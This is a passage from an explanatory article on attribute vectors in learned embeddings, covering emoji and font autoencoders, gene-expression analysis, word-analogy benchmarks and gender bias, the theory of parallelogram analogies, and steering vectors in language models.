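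The system also shows the cosine similarity between attribute vectors. Liu and colleagues interpret vectors at right angles as dimensions that vary independently, and suggest that a set of them could eventually serve as new, meaningful axes for the space. But a right angle doesn't guarantee independence, as the effect of age on glasses in StyleGAN showed.

Finally, users can return to the summary page, which lists the pair alignment of every attribute vector in every model. They can use these scores to choose a model based on the attributes they care about, although the scores have the weaknesses described above.

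### Emojis that grow hair

To try out the system, Liu and colleagues collected about 24,000 emoji images, each 64 × 64 pixels, from several platforms. They trained variational autoencoders that differed only in the size of the latent space, from 4 to 128 dimensions. The validation loss began to level off at 32 dimensions, so they started with that model. Students from a visualisation class then explored the spaces.

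One student built a vector from male faces to female ones. Adding it to the average male face lengthened the hair. The vector also worked on "Man Health Worker", "Man Pilot" and "Man Wearing Turban", and it left the turban unchanged. But it hardly changed "Man", the plain face that should have been the easiest case, and it failed on full-body figures such as "Man Dancing".

The student concluded that the model had learned neither gender nor hair length as a concept, and that the vector simply added dark pixels in particular places. This fits the failures well, because a health worker's head and shoulders occupy roughly the same part of the picture as a pilot's, while a plain face fills the frame and a dancer's head is small. An easy test would be to shift the picture of the pilot a few pixels to one side, encode it again and add the same vector. If the hair appears in its old place instead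 of beside the shifted head, the student was right.

Alternatively, most of the examples may have had shoulders, so the average offset would describe only that kind of picture. The user could check this by building a second vector from plain faces alone. If that vector works on "Man", the model represents the difference for plain faces, but in another direction.

Another student examined a purely stylistic attribute, the thick black outline that most Microsoft emojis have and Twitter's don't. The student built a vector between smileys from the two platforms and applied it to other emojis in the 32-dimensional space, where it added an outline as expected. When the vector was rebuilt in the smaller spaces and applied to a picture of a cookie, it worked less well as the number of dimensions decreased.

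| Dimensions | Result of adding an outline to the cookie |
|---|---|
| 32 | The outline appears as expected |
| 16 | The outline appears, but the cookie's colour changes |
| 8 | The model confuses the outline with the surrounding shadows |
| 4 | A rectangle appears |

In all four spaces, the vector still worked reasonably well on the average smiley, so a user who tested it only there would not have noticed a problem. Liu and colleagues suggest that the smaller spaces represent the outline locally but have too few dimensions for a separate direction that works everywhere. A four-dimensional space has at most four mutually perpendicular directions, and the model must also use them to represent shape, colour and content.

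Part of the decline may occur because a model that describes a whole picture with four numbers can't reproduce the cookie, even before the user adds anything. Decoding the unchanged cookie in each space would show how much of the decline comes from this. The student's comparison also stopped at 32 dimensions, so it doesn't show whether the 64- and 128-dimensional spaces would have been better still.

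These cases show that trying a vector on varied items can expose a failure that its average hides. They don't show how often such failures occur, because the students chose the items and nobody counted successes over a larger sample. Liu and colleagues also didn't run a controlled study of whether people find more problems with this system than with simpler tools.

### Genes in ovarian cancer

The second case tests a published scientific analysis. (A third, on word embeddings, concerns a standard analogy benchmark.) In 2018, Way and Greene used a VAE to compress the activity of 5,000 genes in tumour samples to 100 latent dimensions. They wanted to find the genes that differ most in activity between subtypes of high-grade serous ovarian cancer, such as the immunoreactive and mesenchymal subtypes. They computed the centroid of each subtype, subtracted one from the other, took the coordinate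 with the largest difference, and looked for the genes with the largest decoder weights for that coordinate.

Using one coordinate discards the others. If the difference between two centroids is (3, 4), the larger coordinate accounts for 16/25, or 64%, of the squared length. In 100 dimensions, the share can be far smaller. The share also depends on how the axes are oriented. After a suitable rotation, the same difference becomes (5, 0), and one coordinate contains all of it.

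Liu and Heer describe a different procedure in notes published with their code. They decoded both centroids into full gene profiles and subtracted one profile from the other. They then kept the genes with the most extreme differences in each direction, about 0.6% at each end, or about 31 of the 5,000 genes. They chose that percentage because it is the share of a normal distribution that lies more than 2.5 standard deviations from the mean on one side.

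The new lists shared few genes with Way and Greene's, and in several cases none. Two lists of 31 genes picked at random from 5,000 would share 0.2 genes on average. So the two methods sometimes agreed no better than chance, even though they started from the same model and the same patients.

The discarded coordinates may not explain all of this, because Liu and Heer also ran the full decoder instead of inspecting its weights, and they chose the cutoff differently. To isolate the effect of the coordinates, they could have moved one centroid along only the largest coordinate of the difference, decoded the result, and applied the same cutoff as before.

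A second comparison shows that a single coordinate can be good enough. Way and Greene had found that coordinate 82 distinguished male from female patients. Liu and Heer fitted a linear classifier to all 100 coordinates, and it classified 99.7% of the patients in its training data correctly. Its normal was 44° away from the axis of coordinate 82 (a cosine of 0.722), yet the 17 genes that differed most were the same as in the original study. Probably a few genes differ so strongly between the sexes that even a rough direction is enough to identify them. The VAE had also encoded much of this difference in one coordinate, which it had not done for the subtypes. This can happen because a VAE's axes aren't entirely arbitrary, as Rolínek and colleagues showed.

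Disagreement between the lists doesn't establish which is better. According to Liu and Heer, their vectors appear to separate the subtypes more clearly than the original coordinates do. But they built the vectors from the subtype labels, so some improvement is expected. Patients left out of the calculation would provide a fairer test. The new lists also pointed to different biological pathways, which Liu and Heer said they lacked the biological knowledge to judge. They sent the analysis to Way and Greene, who agreed that the approach was correct. The case is a good argument against relying on one coordinate, but it is much weaker evidence for any particular gene because no laboratory work has confirmed the new genes.

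The size of the latent space also affects the results. *Compressing gene expression data using multiple latent space dimensionalities* (Way, Zietz and colleagues, 2020) notes that most researchers fit a single algorithm with a single number of dimensions, and reports that spaces of different sizes capture complementary biology. A gene that appears on the list in several spaces would be a better candidate for laboratory tests than one that appears only with 100 dimensions.

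No choice of vector can settle whether the subtypes differ in their cancer cells or in the mixture of cells in each sample. According to *Transcriptomic subtypes in high-grade serous ovarian cancer*, a 2026 analysis of 1,834 tumours, the four subtypes largely reflect that mixture. Cell-type proportions alone predicted the subtype with high accuracy, and the effect was most consistent for the mesenchymal subtype. A vector from the immunoreactive to the mesenchymal centroid may therefore mostly replace immune cells with connective tissue. Many of the genes it identifies could be markers of those tissues, even if the cancer cells are much the same in both subtypes.

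## Word analogies as a test of attribute vectors

A word embedding has no decoder, so a user can't see what a word turns into after adding an attribute vector to it. Researchers instead test the addition with analogies whose answers they know. If "king" is to "queen" as "son" is to "daughter", the step from "king" to "queen" should also lead from "son" to "daughter":

queen − king + son ≈ daughter.

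In their paper on Latent Space Cartography, Liu and colleagues print this sum as king − son + queen, apparently by mistake. For any analogy a : a* :: b : b*, the program looks for the word x with the highest value of

cos(x, a* − a + b),

leaving out the three query words a, a* and b. The answer counts as correct only if x is b*.

The usual benchmark, which Mikolov and colleagues published in 2013, has 19,544 analogy questions in 14 categories. The categories cover either grammar, such as singular and plural, or facts, such as countries and their capitals. In the category of male and female words, each of the 23 pairs is combined with every other pair, which gives 23 × 22 = 506 questions. One of the two categories on capitals has 4,524 questions, so it affects the overall score about nine times as much as the category of male and female words.

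### Why leaving out the query words matters

Suppose a program has to complete "apple is to apples as dog is to ...". With the invented vectors below, the step from "apple" to "apples" is (1, 0), and the step from "dog" to "dogs" is (0, 1). These steps are at right angles, so the first doesn't turn "dog" into its plural. Adding it to "dog" gives (11, 0), but "dogs" is at (10, 1).

| Word | Vector | Cosine with (11, 0) | Query word? |
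|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (10, 0) | 1.000 | yes |
| dogs | (10, 1) | 0.995 | no |
| wolf | (8, 4) | 0.894 | no |
| apples | (1, 10) | 0.100 | yes |
| apple | (0, 10) | 0.000 | yes |

The nearest word is "dog" itself. The program excludes the query words, so it returns "dogs", which is counted as correct, but it does so only because "dogs" was already the closest word to "dog". Subtracting the step instead of adding it gives (9, 0) and the same answer.

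Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, measured how often this happens by running the benchmark on word2vec embeddings with several controls. The embeddings differed in how many words on each side of a word counted as its context during training. When he allowed the query words as answers, the nearest word was b in 93% of cases and a* in another 5%. He then excluded the query words again and compared the normal method with two simpler ones. One ignores the example pair and returns the nearest neighbour of b. The other ignores only a and returns the word closest to a* + b.

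| Context words on each side | Normal method | Nearest neighbour of b | Nearest to a* + b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.32 |

With five context words, answering with the nearest neighbour of b, without using the offset, gets 40% of the normal score. The embedding with the lowest total score, 0.53, gains most from the offset, so it provides the best evidence of consistent offsets, even though choosing by total score would have ruled it out.

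Results also differ greatly between categories. For plurals, returning the nearest neighbour was right 70% of the time, and moving in the *opposite* direction was still right 45% of the time. For superlatives such as "bad" and "worst", the simpler methods did poorly, so success there is better evidence that the offset contributes to the answer.

Linzen's other control reversed each question. If the step from city to state is consistent, subtracting it should work as well as adding it. But accuracy fell by 0.11 on average, and from 0.69 to 0.17 for American cities and their states. One reason is that a state has many cities. If the same step led from both Chicago and Springfield to Illinois, the two cities would need identical vectors. Across categories, the change in accuracy correlated with the change for the method that ignores the offset (r = 0.72), which suggests that much of the change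 came from the words' neighbourhoods.

Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017) reach a similar conclusion in *The (too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*. They find that the offset method depends on how similar the words' vectors already are, and that two methods with higher accuracy share this weakness. They reject analogies both as a benchmark and as a model of how embeddings represent relations.

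Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, measured the effect of excluding the query words from the possible answers on a widely used word2vec embedding of Google News. When they allowed the query words as answers, accuracy on the benchmark fell from 0.74 to 0.21. The accuracy of a variant of the method that multiplies and divides the cosines instead of adding and subtracting them fell from 0.75 to 0.47.

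However, allowing the query words as answers makes the test too strict. Suppose the example pair gave the step (0, 0.4), which points exactly from "dog" to "dogs" but is too short. The result, (10, 0.4), is still closer to "dog", so a perfectly aligned offset would fail. Linzen also notes that a person solving an analogy would rule out the words in the question. He objects that a program's success is weaker evidence about the geometry of the embedding when the query words are excluded. Comparing the normal score with the score for the nearest neighbour of b avoids both problems better than changing the rule. Pair alignment, with mismatched pairs as a control, doesn't require a search for the nearest word.

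### Present tense and participle in GloVe

Liu and colleagues used Latent Space Cartography to examine one category of the benchmark, verbs and their participles, in ready-made GloVe embeddings. They kept the 10,000 most frequent words, which left 600 questions, corresponding to 25 verb pairs.

| Dimensions | Correct answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 317 of 600 | 52.8% |
| 100 | 468 of 600 | 78.0% |
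| 300 | 472 of 600 | 78.7% |

The system's measures were consistent with these scores. In 50 dimensions, the hulls around the two groups of words overlapped and the pairs were less parallel than in the larger embeddings. Liu and colleagues infer that the test measures linear regularity, but they tested only three embeddings and one relation, which is limited support. They also don't report how often the participle was already the verb's nearest neighbour, so part of the rise in score from 50 to 100 dimensions could come from better neighbourhoods.

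Their individual examples show how the score can mislead. They computed one attribute vector from all the pairs, added it to single verbs, and compared each verb's neighbours before and after.

- **dance:** "Dancing" is already the nearest neighbour of "dance". Adding the vector makes hardly any difference, but the answer counts as correct.
- **slow:** "Slowing" is not among the listed neighbours of "slow". The vector brings it into the list, but other words remain closer, so the answer counts as wrong.
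- **sing:** "Singing" is the third-nearest neighbour of "sing". The vector raises its cosine similarity by 9% but leaves it in third place, so this answer is wrong too. In the other direction, "sing" is already the nearest neighbour of "singing", and the answer counts as correct.

The vector therefore has a larger effect for "slow" than for "dance" but is credited with less. A user can avoid this by recording the expected word's rank and similarity before and after adding the vector. The change in similarity shows what the vector contributed even when the top-ranked word stays the same.

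### The gender direction

The best-known use of word offsets is to look for stereotypes. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) projected the names of occupations in the Google News embedding onto the difference between the vectors for "she" and "he". "Homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" were furthest towards "she", and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" were furthest towards "he".

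They then asked American crowd workers which occupations were stereotypically male or female. The ratings correlated moderately (0.51) with the occupations' positions on the axis. Positions in the Google News embedding correlated much more strongly (0.81) with those in a GloVe embedding of web pages, so the pattern doesn't depend on one training program or one collection of text.

An axis based on a single pair of words is unreliable because the words can have other meanings. "Man" can also be an exclamation or a verb, and "grandfather" has a legal sense, as in grandfathering a regulation, which "grandmother" lacks. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the offsets of ten gendered pairs were not parallel. They ran PCA on the offsets and used the first component, g, as the gender direction, since it accounted for most of the variance, far more than for random vectors. They measured how gendered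 a set of supposedly neutral words was by averaging |cos(w, g)| over the words w.

For 327 occupations the average was 0.08. They regard this as confirmation that many occupations have a substantial gender component, but random directions in 300 dimensions would average about 0.05, so the typical occupation is only somewhat more gendered than expected by chance. The order of the occupations along the axis is stronger evidence than this average.

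Gender also affects axes that aren't defined by it. On an axis from "football" to "softball", the five occupations nearest the softball end included "receptionist", "registered nurse" and "waitress". Bolukbasi and colleagues measured gender's contribution to the similarity between two words by removing the component along g from both, rescaling them to length 1 and computing the similarity again. If the similarity fell from 0.30 to 0.10, for example, gender would account for 67% of it. Gender did account for 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball", but −1% for "pitcher", as expected for a word from the sport. After they removed the gender component from neutral words throughout the embedding, "infielder" and "major leaguer" replaced "receptionist" and "waitress" among the top five.

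Liu and colleagues reproduced the main finding interactively. They built an attribute vector from the benchmark's family words, such as "uncle" and "aunt", then brushed over the region around the female examples. That region contained "mother", as expected, but also "pink". The region around the male examples contained "director", "mayor", "victory" and "hero". Brushing can reveal words that nobody thought to test, whereas Bolukbasi and colleagues had to choose which occupations to test beforehand.

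Most of the 10,000 words also lay towards the male end. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the training text contains more about men. That may be true, but the midpoint between two groups of family words isn't necessarily neutral. "King" and "son" may occur in more varied contexts than "queen" and "aunt". Projecting the same words onto a few unrelated axes would show whether such an imbalance is unusual.

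The exclusion rule affects the famous analogies but not these projections, which don't involve a search for the nearest word. Nissim and colleagues repeated three of the analogies on the Google News embedding with the standard formula.

| Query | Query words excluded | Query words allowed |
|---|---|---|
| man : doctor :: woman : ? | gynecologist | doctor |
| he : doctor :: she : ? | nurse | doctor |
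| man : computer programmer :: woman : ? | homemaker | computer programmer |

The usual rule excludes query words, so the program can't answer "doctor" however unbiased the embedding is. The answer "nurse" therefore isn't evidence that the embedding ranks "nurse" above "doctor" for a woman. If the program may return query words, the answer "doctor" isn't evidence of fairness either, because in Linzen's figures such a program nearly always repeats b. Nissim and colleagues' program also answered that man is to king as woman is to king.

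Bolukbasi and colleagues also had a program choose both words in each pair. It scored each pair x, y by how nearly parallel x − y was to she − he, and rejected pairs whose vectors were more than a distance of 1 apart. The program produced 150 pairs. At least five of the ten crowd workers considered 72 of them appropriate, such as "queen" and "king", and 29 stereotyped. This method depends less on the researcher's choice of query. However, it can't pair a word with itself, because the difference is zero and has no direction.

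The results also depend on the settings. When Nissim and colleagues used this formula to find the female counterpart of "doctor", it returned "midwife" with the original settings, a vocabulary of 50,000 words and a threshold of 1. With 10,000 words it returned "nurse", and with 100,000 it returned "gynecologist", which was just outside the original vocabulary as the 51,839th most frequent word. Lowering the threshold to 0.8 with the original vocabulary gave "doctors".

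Researchers can also find bias by searching through the answers until one fits what they expect. Nissim and colleagues describe how Manzini and colleagues, looking for racial bias, accidentally ran a query backwards and still reported an example that appeared to support their hypothesis, which they had picked from further down the list of answers. Nissim and colleagues accept that word embeddings contain human biases, but they argue that analogies are a poor way to measure them and that anyone who reports the tenth answer should also report the nine above it.

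### Plots designed for analogy pairs

Researchers often illustrate analogies with a PCA map in which lines join the words of each pair. But PCA ignores the pairs and shows the directions in which the words vary most. With singular and plural nouns, it separates fruits from animals and hides the direction from singular to plural. *Visual Exploration of Semantic Relationships in Neural Word Embeddings*, by Shusen Liu, Bremer and colleagues, presents two projections that use the pairs.

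Both start with a linear classifier that separates the two groups, for example singulars from plurals. Its normal becomes the horizontal axis. In the simpler design, the vertical axis is the first principal component of the words in one group, which spreads out subgroups such as fruits and animals. The other design looks for a vertical direction w that makes the lines between paired words as level as possible. It minimises

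Σ (d − w · v)² + λ‖w‖²,

where v is the difference between two words. For an analogy pair, the target d is 0, so both words should have the same height. For two words from the same group, d is their actual distance, which prevents all the words from collapsing onto one spot. The program finally makes w perpendicular to the horizontal axis.

These plots can create the pattern they are meant to reveal. A typical category has about 30 pairs, or 60 words, in 300 dimensions. With so few points in so many dimensions, a flat boundary can separate almost any two groups, and the lines joining the pairs will then all run from left to right. Shusen Liu and colleagues therefore apply the same projection to many sets of random word pairs and add up the angles between the lines in each plot. The user can then compare the total for the real pairs with the distribution of random totals. Countries and capitals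 fell far outside this distribution, while adjectives and their opposites were closer to the random results.

This check guards against the worst error, but they acknowledge that random pairs are an easy standard to beat. They suggest drawing pairs from two random word categories instead. Mismatching the words in the real pairs, as Fournier and colleagues did, would be even stricter.

A histogram of the angles between offsets in the full space is a further safeguard against offsets that look parallel only on the PCA map. Countries and nationalities had one of the most orderly maps of the 14 categories, yet most of the cosine distances between their offsets were 0.3 to 0.5. If cosine distance has its usual meaning, 1 minus cosine similarity, those offsets were about 45° to 60° apart. One of the language researchers who tried the tool was surprised by how many categories looked parallel on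 the map but weren't in the full space.

### When co-occurrence produces parallelograms

Since real offsets are often far from parallel, it is worth asking why any of them should be. In an exact analogy, the four words form a parallelogram. Theories of when this happens start from the statistics behind the embedding. Let p(c | w) be the probability of finding the word c near the word w, and p(c) its overall probability. The *pointwise mutual information*, or PMI, is

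PMI(w, c) = log [p(c | w) / p(c)].

PMI(w, c) is positive when c occurs near w more often than elsewhere. The theories treat an embedding as a set of vectors in which the dot product w · c approximates PMI(w, c).

One condition for a parallelogram concerns ratios. For every word c in the vocabulary,

p(c | king) / p(c | queen) = p(c | man) / p(c | woman).

For instance, if "she" is ten times as common near "queen" as near "king", it must also be ten times as common near "woman" as near "man". If "crown" is equally common near "king" and "queen", it must be equally common near "man" and "woman", however rare it is there. Taking logarithms turns the ratios into differences, and p(c) cancels:

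(king − queen) · c = (man − woman) · c.

If this holds for every c, and the vectors c span the whole space, the two offsets must be equal. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, credit this derivation to Ethayarajh and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, and point out that it needs exact equality and an embedding with enough dimensions to reproduce every PMI value. The derivation doesn't show how close to equal the ratios must be in practice, or how many dimensions are enough. Ethayarajh and colleagues later revised part of their proof and stated some of its assumptions more explicitly.

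Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, use a condition on combinations of words. Two combinations *paraphrase* each other if they predict the same surrounding words:

p(c | king, woman) ≈ p(c | man, queen) for every word c.

If the words within each combination occur independently, both overall and near any given c, each side of this equation depends on a sum of PMI values. This gives king + woman ≈ man + queen, a rearrangement of the analogy. Because real words aren't independent and a paraphrase is rarely perfect, Allen and Hospedales include error terms that show what makes an analogy inexact.

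Korchinski and colleagues ask why the ratios should match at all. In their model, each word is a list α of d attributes with values +1 or −1, such as female or male and royal or not. Each attribute affects the word's company independently of the others, so the co-occurrence of words i and j, relative to chance, is a product with one factor per attribute:

M(i, j) = P(i, j) / (P(i)P(j)) = Πₖ P⁽ᵏ⁾(αᵢᵏ, αⱼᵏ).

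In the simplest version, the factor for attribute k is 1 + sₖ if the two words have the same value for it and 1 − sₖ if they don't. Suppose s is 0.5 for gender and 0.2 for royalty. "King" and "man" share only their gender, so M is 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. "Queen" and "man" share neither, so M is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The table compares the offsets king − queen and man − woman, using M and its logarithm, the PMI.

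| Nearby word | king − queen in M | man − woman in M | king − queen in log M | man − woman in log M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| man | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the royalty factor cancels and the two offsets are equal. In general, if the attributes satisfy

α_D = α_A − α_B + α_C,

embeddings built from log M satisfy W_D = W_A − W_B + W_C exactly, whatever the strengths sₖ. For embeddings built directly from M, this holds only approximately and under narrow conditions: the strengths must be small and nearly equal, and the embedding must have no more than d + 1 dimensions.

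Wikipedia's co-occurrence statistics behave in much the same way. Using a vocabulary of 10,000 words, Korchinski and colleagues found that embeddings from log M solved more analogies than embeddings from M, and that the accuracy of the log M embeddings levelled off with more dimensions. The GloVe scores for participles show a similar plateau, with 78.0% at 100 dimensions and 78.7% at 300.

The model also explains why analogies between male and female words still work when researchers delete every co-occurrence of "king" with "queen", "man" with "woman" and so on. The offset depends on how each word relates to all the others, and the deletions remove little of that information. With eight attributes there are 256 words and 65,536 entries in M, and the deleted pairs account for only 256 of those entries. Korchinski and colleagues confirmed on Wikipedia text that such deletions hardly reduce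 accuracy.

They acknowledge that some words have several meanings, like "bank", and that some attributes form hierarchies. Independence is also a strong assumption, and the gender pairs show how it fails. "Regulation" occurs more often near "grandfather" than near "grandmother" for reasons that don't apply to "man" and "woman", so the ratios differ and the offsets can't be equal. *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* (Chen, Peterson and Griffiths, 2017) compared parallelograms with people's judgements of how similar two relations are, and found that parallelograms fit some kinds of relation better than others.

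According to the theory, an attribute vector should work better when its example pairs resemble the items to be changed. In Heimerl and Gleicher's test, the offset from "sister" to "brother" moved "aunt" to a more convincing neighbourhood than the offset from "woman" to "man" did. Aunts and sisters are both relatives, so a change of gender probably alters the words around them in similar ways.

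## When no single attribute vector exists

A difference of means exists for any two groups of items, even groups that have nothing to do with an attribute. Suppose a user of the font tool sorts 20 fonts into two boxes at random, ten in each. The tool still produces a slider. If the 40 latent coordinates are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1, the vector between the centroids is about √(40 × 2/10) = 2.8 long. The group means are then 2.8 standard deviations apart along this vector, so a dividing line halfway between them puts more than 90% of the 20 fonts on the correct side. New fonts would fall on either side at random.

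An attribute has a single vector, for a given set of items, if one constant displacement changes the attribute in nearly all of them and changes little else. Having a vector doesn't show this, and neither does a clean separation of the examples. The answer depends on the items, as with the student's hair vector, which worked for emojis with a head and shoulders but not for dancers. It also depends on how many failures and side effects the user decides are acceptable.

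Each item has an ideal displacement, the vector from its embedding to that of an otherwise identical item with the attribute changed. A single attribute vector exists to the extent that these displacements are equal across items.

In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence*, Carter and Nielsen point out that there is no reason to expect in advance that a single vector will make any font bold. Type designers follow quite different rules when they make serif and sans-serif fonts bold, so the two kinds probably need very different vectors.

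Suppose the ideal displacement from a font to its bold version is (3, 4) for every serif font and (3, −4) for every sans-serif font. If the examples include equal numbers of both, the tool computes the vector (3, 0). Applying it leaves every font 4 units from its proper bold version, slightly closer than the original 5. If eight of the ten pairs of examples are sans-serif, the vector is (3, −2.4). Sans-serif fonts then end up only 1.6 units from their proper bold versions, but serif fonts end up 6.4 units away, further than where they started.

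Carter and Nielsen did not measure such displacements. A user with regular and bold versions of the same typefaces could encode both versions of each and compare the displacements directly.

### What averaging hides

Take n example pairs, rescale each offset to length 1, and let c be the average cosine between two different offsets. The squared length of the average offset is the sum of all n² dot products divided by n². In n of these products an offset meets itself, which gives 1, and the other n(n − 1) products average c. The squared length is therefore

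[n + n(n − 1)c] / n² = (1 + (n − 1)c) / n.

| Average cosine c | Length for n = 10 | Length for n = 100 | Length for n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

As the number of pairs grows, the length of the average offset approaches √c. With ten pairs, unrelated offsets still average to a length of 0.32, so a weak shared direction is hard to distinguish from none in a small set of examples.

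This length is also the average cosine between the individual offsets and the attribute vector. At 0.24, a typical offset is about 76° away from the attribute vector. Real offsets differ in length, so the comparable figure is the length of the average offset divided by the average length of the offsets. If a tool rescales every attribute vector to length 1, the user can no longer see from its length that the offsets point in different directions. Without rescaling, the slider has a weak effect, and the user is likely to push it further, in a direction that suits hardly any item.

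The average offset can also be short because the items form two groups, each with a good vector of its own. Suppose the offset is (1, 0) for 50 items and (−1, 0) for another 50. The average offset is zero, and the average pairwise cosine is −0.01, about the same as for random directions. A histogram of the cosines shows the difference, because it has peaks at 1 and −1. If the split is 60 to 40, the average offset is (0.2, 0), and adding it moves 40 of the 100 items away from the attribute.

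### Causes of failure

The model may not encode the attribute at all. The font model was trained only on pictures of letters, so it has no direct information about whether a font is free or sold under licence. A user who sorts fonts by price will still get a vector, but it will reflect whatever else differs between the two groups, such as how carefully the designers drew the letters. Only a different model or different training data could fix this.

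In Carter and Nielsen's example, the model does encode the attribute, but the displacement that changes it depends on the rest of the item. Separate vectors for serif and sans-serif fonts might then be enough. Using separate vectors becomes impractical when the displacement changes gradually from item to item or depends on several other attributes at once.

Some attributes form a circle. If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around one, the steps from each day to the next have the same length, but each step's direction is turned about 51° from the previous one. The seven steps add up to zero, so averaging them gives the zero vector, which can't represent "one day later". A rotation by one-seventh of a turn describes the change exactly, but it needs two dimensions and moves each day in a different direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024),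 Engels, Michaud and colleagues found circles of this kind for weekdays and months in the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to calculate with days and months.

Colours behave similarly. In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) computed vectors for 100 hues in three models that accept both images and text. The hues formed a closed loop, so no constant vector can shift every hue a little further round the colour wheel. The loop was also uneven, because the shades that English speakers call green lay close together.

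An attribute can also be entangled with others, as smiling was with femininity. The vector then changes those other attributes too, so it fails the second half of the definition. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, cites a case in which steering a language model towards positive sentiment also made it refuse fewer harmful requests. Better examples can't always remove such a link. Toxic text is usually negative, so a vector against toxicity will probably also make text more positive.

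Finally, a direction may separate the examples well but have little effect on what the model produces. Savietto and colleagues tried to make models misreport the colour of objects in 60 photographs. They obtained a vector for each colour in two ways, by training a classifier and by subtracting the overall centroid from the centroid of images with that colour. To turn red into blue, they removed each image patch's component along the red vector and added an equal component along the blue one. The change was therefore always in the same direction, but its size depended on how much red the patch contained.

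| Source of the colour vectors | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL2.5 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 3.7% | 61.1% | 3.7% |
| Centroid | 84.7% | 88.4% | 95.7% |

The percentages show how often the model reported the new colour. Savietto and colleagues suspect that the classifiers learned shortcuts. For example, suppose the first coordinate of an image is redness plus brightness, and the second is brightness alone. Subtracting the second from the first recovers redness exactly, so the ideal classifier uses the direction (1, −1). But a red object differs from the same object in another colour by (1, 0). Moving along the classifier's direction also changes the brightness coordinate, which may produce a combination the model has never encountered.

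The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of the method, because the classifiers learned from scenes with several objects and the centroids came from images with one. Centroids also aren't always better. In the earlier example with eight faces, the imbalance between women and men skewed the difference of means but not the classifier. A direction that separates the examples well is worth trying, but only the model's output can show that it works.

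### Steering vectors in a language model

Language models let researchers count failures over thousands of items. A *steering vector* is an attribute vector that a program adds to a model's internal activations while the model processes or writes text. Braun studied steering vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, which Meta released in 2023. One behaviour was a preference for small immediate rewards. A typical question offered 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week, and the model had to answer A or B.

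For each behaviour, Braun took 250 questions and gave the model each one twice, once with the letter of the answer that matched the behaviour attached and once with the other letter. The offset for each question was the difference between the two activations at the 13th of the model's 32 layers, where each activation is a list of 4,096 numbers. The steering vector was the average of the 250 offsets.

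Braun then added the vector while the model answered 500 new questions. The measure of success was the change in

logit(matching answer) − logit(other answer),

where a *logit* is the score that the model gives to a possible next word before converting the scores into probabilities. A rise of 2.12, the lowest average among the results for the six most steerable behaviours, multiplies the odds of the matching answer over the other one by about 8.

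On average, the vectors made the matching answer more likely, but they made it less likely for about a third of all questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50%, depending on the behaviour.

The result was predicted by how closely the offsets agreed with the steering vector, measured by their average cosine with it, and by how well the vector separated the two groups of activations, measured by Cohen's d. Across the 36 behaviours, each property had a statistically significant rank correlation with the average effect, the share of questions that moved the wrong way, and a ranking of the behaviours by how strongly they responded to different amounts of steering.

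A steering vector can be useful even when the offsets averaged to make it are not nearly parallel. For the most steerable behaviours, a typical offset was about twice as long as the steering vector. For the least steerable, it was more than four times as long. The offsets for any one behaviour had fairly similar lengths, so we can use the averaging formula to estimate roughly how well they agreed. The average cosine between two offsets was about 0.25 for the most steerable behaviours and no more than about 0.06 for the least.

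Part of the disagreement may come from the question format. The offset includes the step from the letter B to the letter A when A is the matching answer, and the reverse step when B is. Like the opposite subgroups above, these steps cancel in the average but make the offsets less parallel, regardless of how the model represents the behaviour. Tan and colleagues had earlier traced some of the unreliability to a bias towards particular answer letters. Braun treats this as one case of a more general disagreement among offsets.

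Changing the training prompts didn't make steering vectors reliable. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) compared seven kinds of prompt, some of which began with an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, or with five worked examples. No kind was clearly better, though the vectors they produced for the same behaviour differed greatly, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. They conclude that unreliability is mainly a property of how the model represents the behaviour, and that changing the training examples probably can't remove it.

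The same comparison shows a weakness in agreement as a measure. Prompts with instructions produced much more parallel offsets, but the resulting vectors steered no more reliably. If every positive prompt begins with one instruction and every negative prompt with another, all the offsets include the difference between the two instructions, so they will be fairly parallel even if the behaviour has no direction of its own. Agreement is therefore useful for comparing attributes measured in the same way, but a high value alone means little.

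Separation is also weak evidence when a classifier chooses the direction. For the least steerable behaviours, the two groups overlapped heavily along the steering vectors but hardly at all along directions found by logistic regression. This does not show that a better vector was available, because Braun measured the overlap on the same 1,000 activations that had trained the classifier, and in 4,096 dimensions even random groups of that size would separate.

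### A missing vector or an expensive search

Braun tested every behaviour at the same layer, and mostly at the same strength. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* that this practice makes steering with a single vector ("rank-1" steering) look worse than it is. They think a useful vector often exists, but finding the right layer and strength for it can take many attempts.

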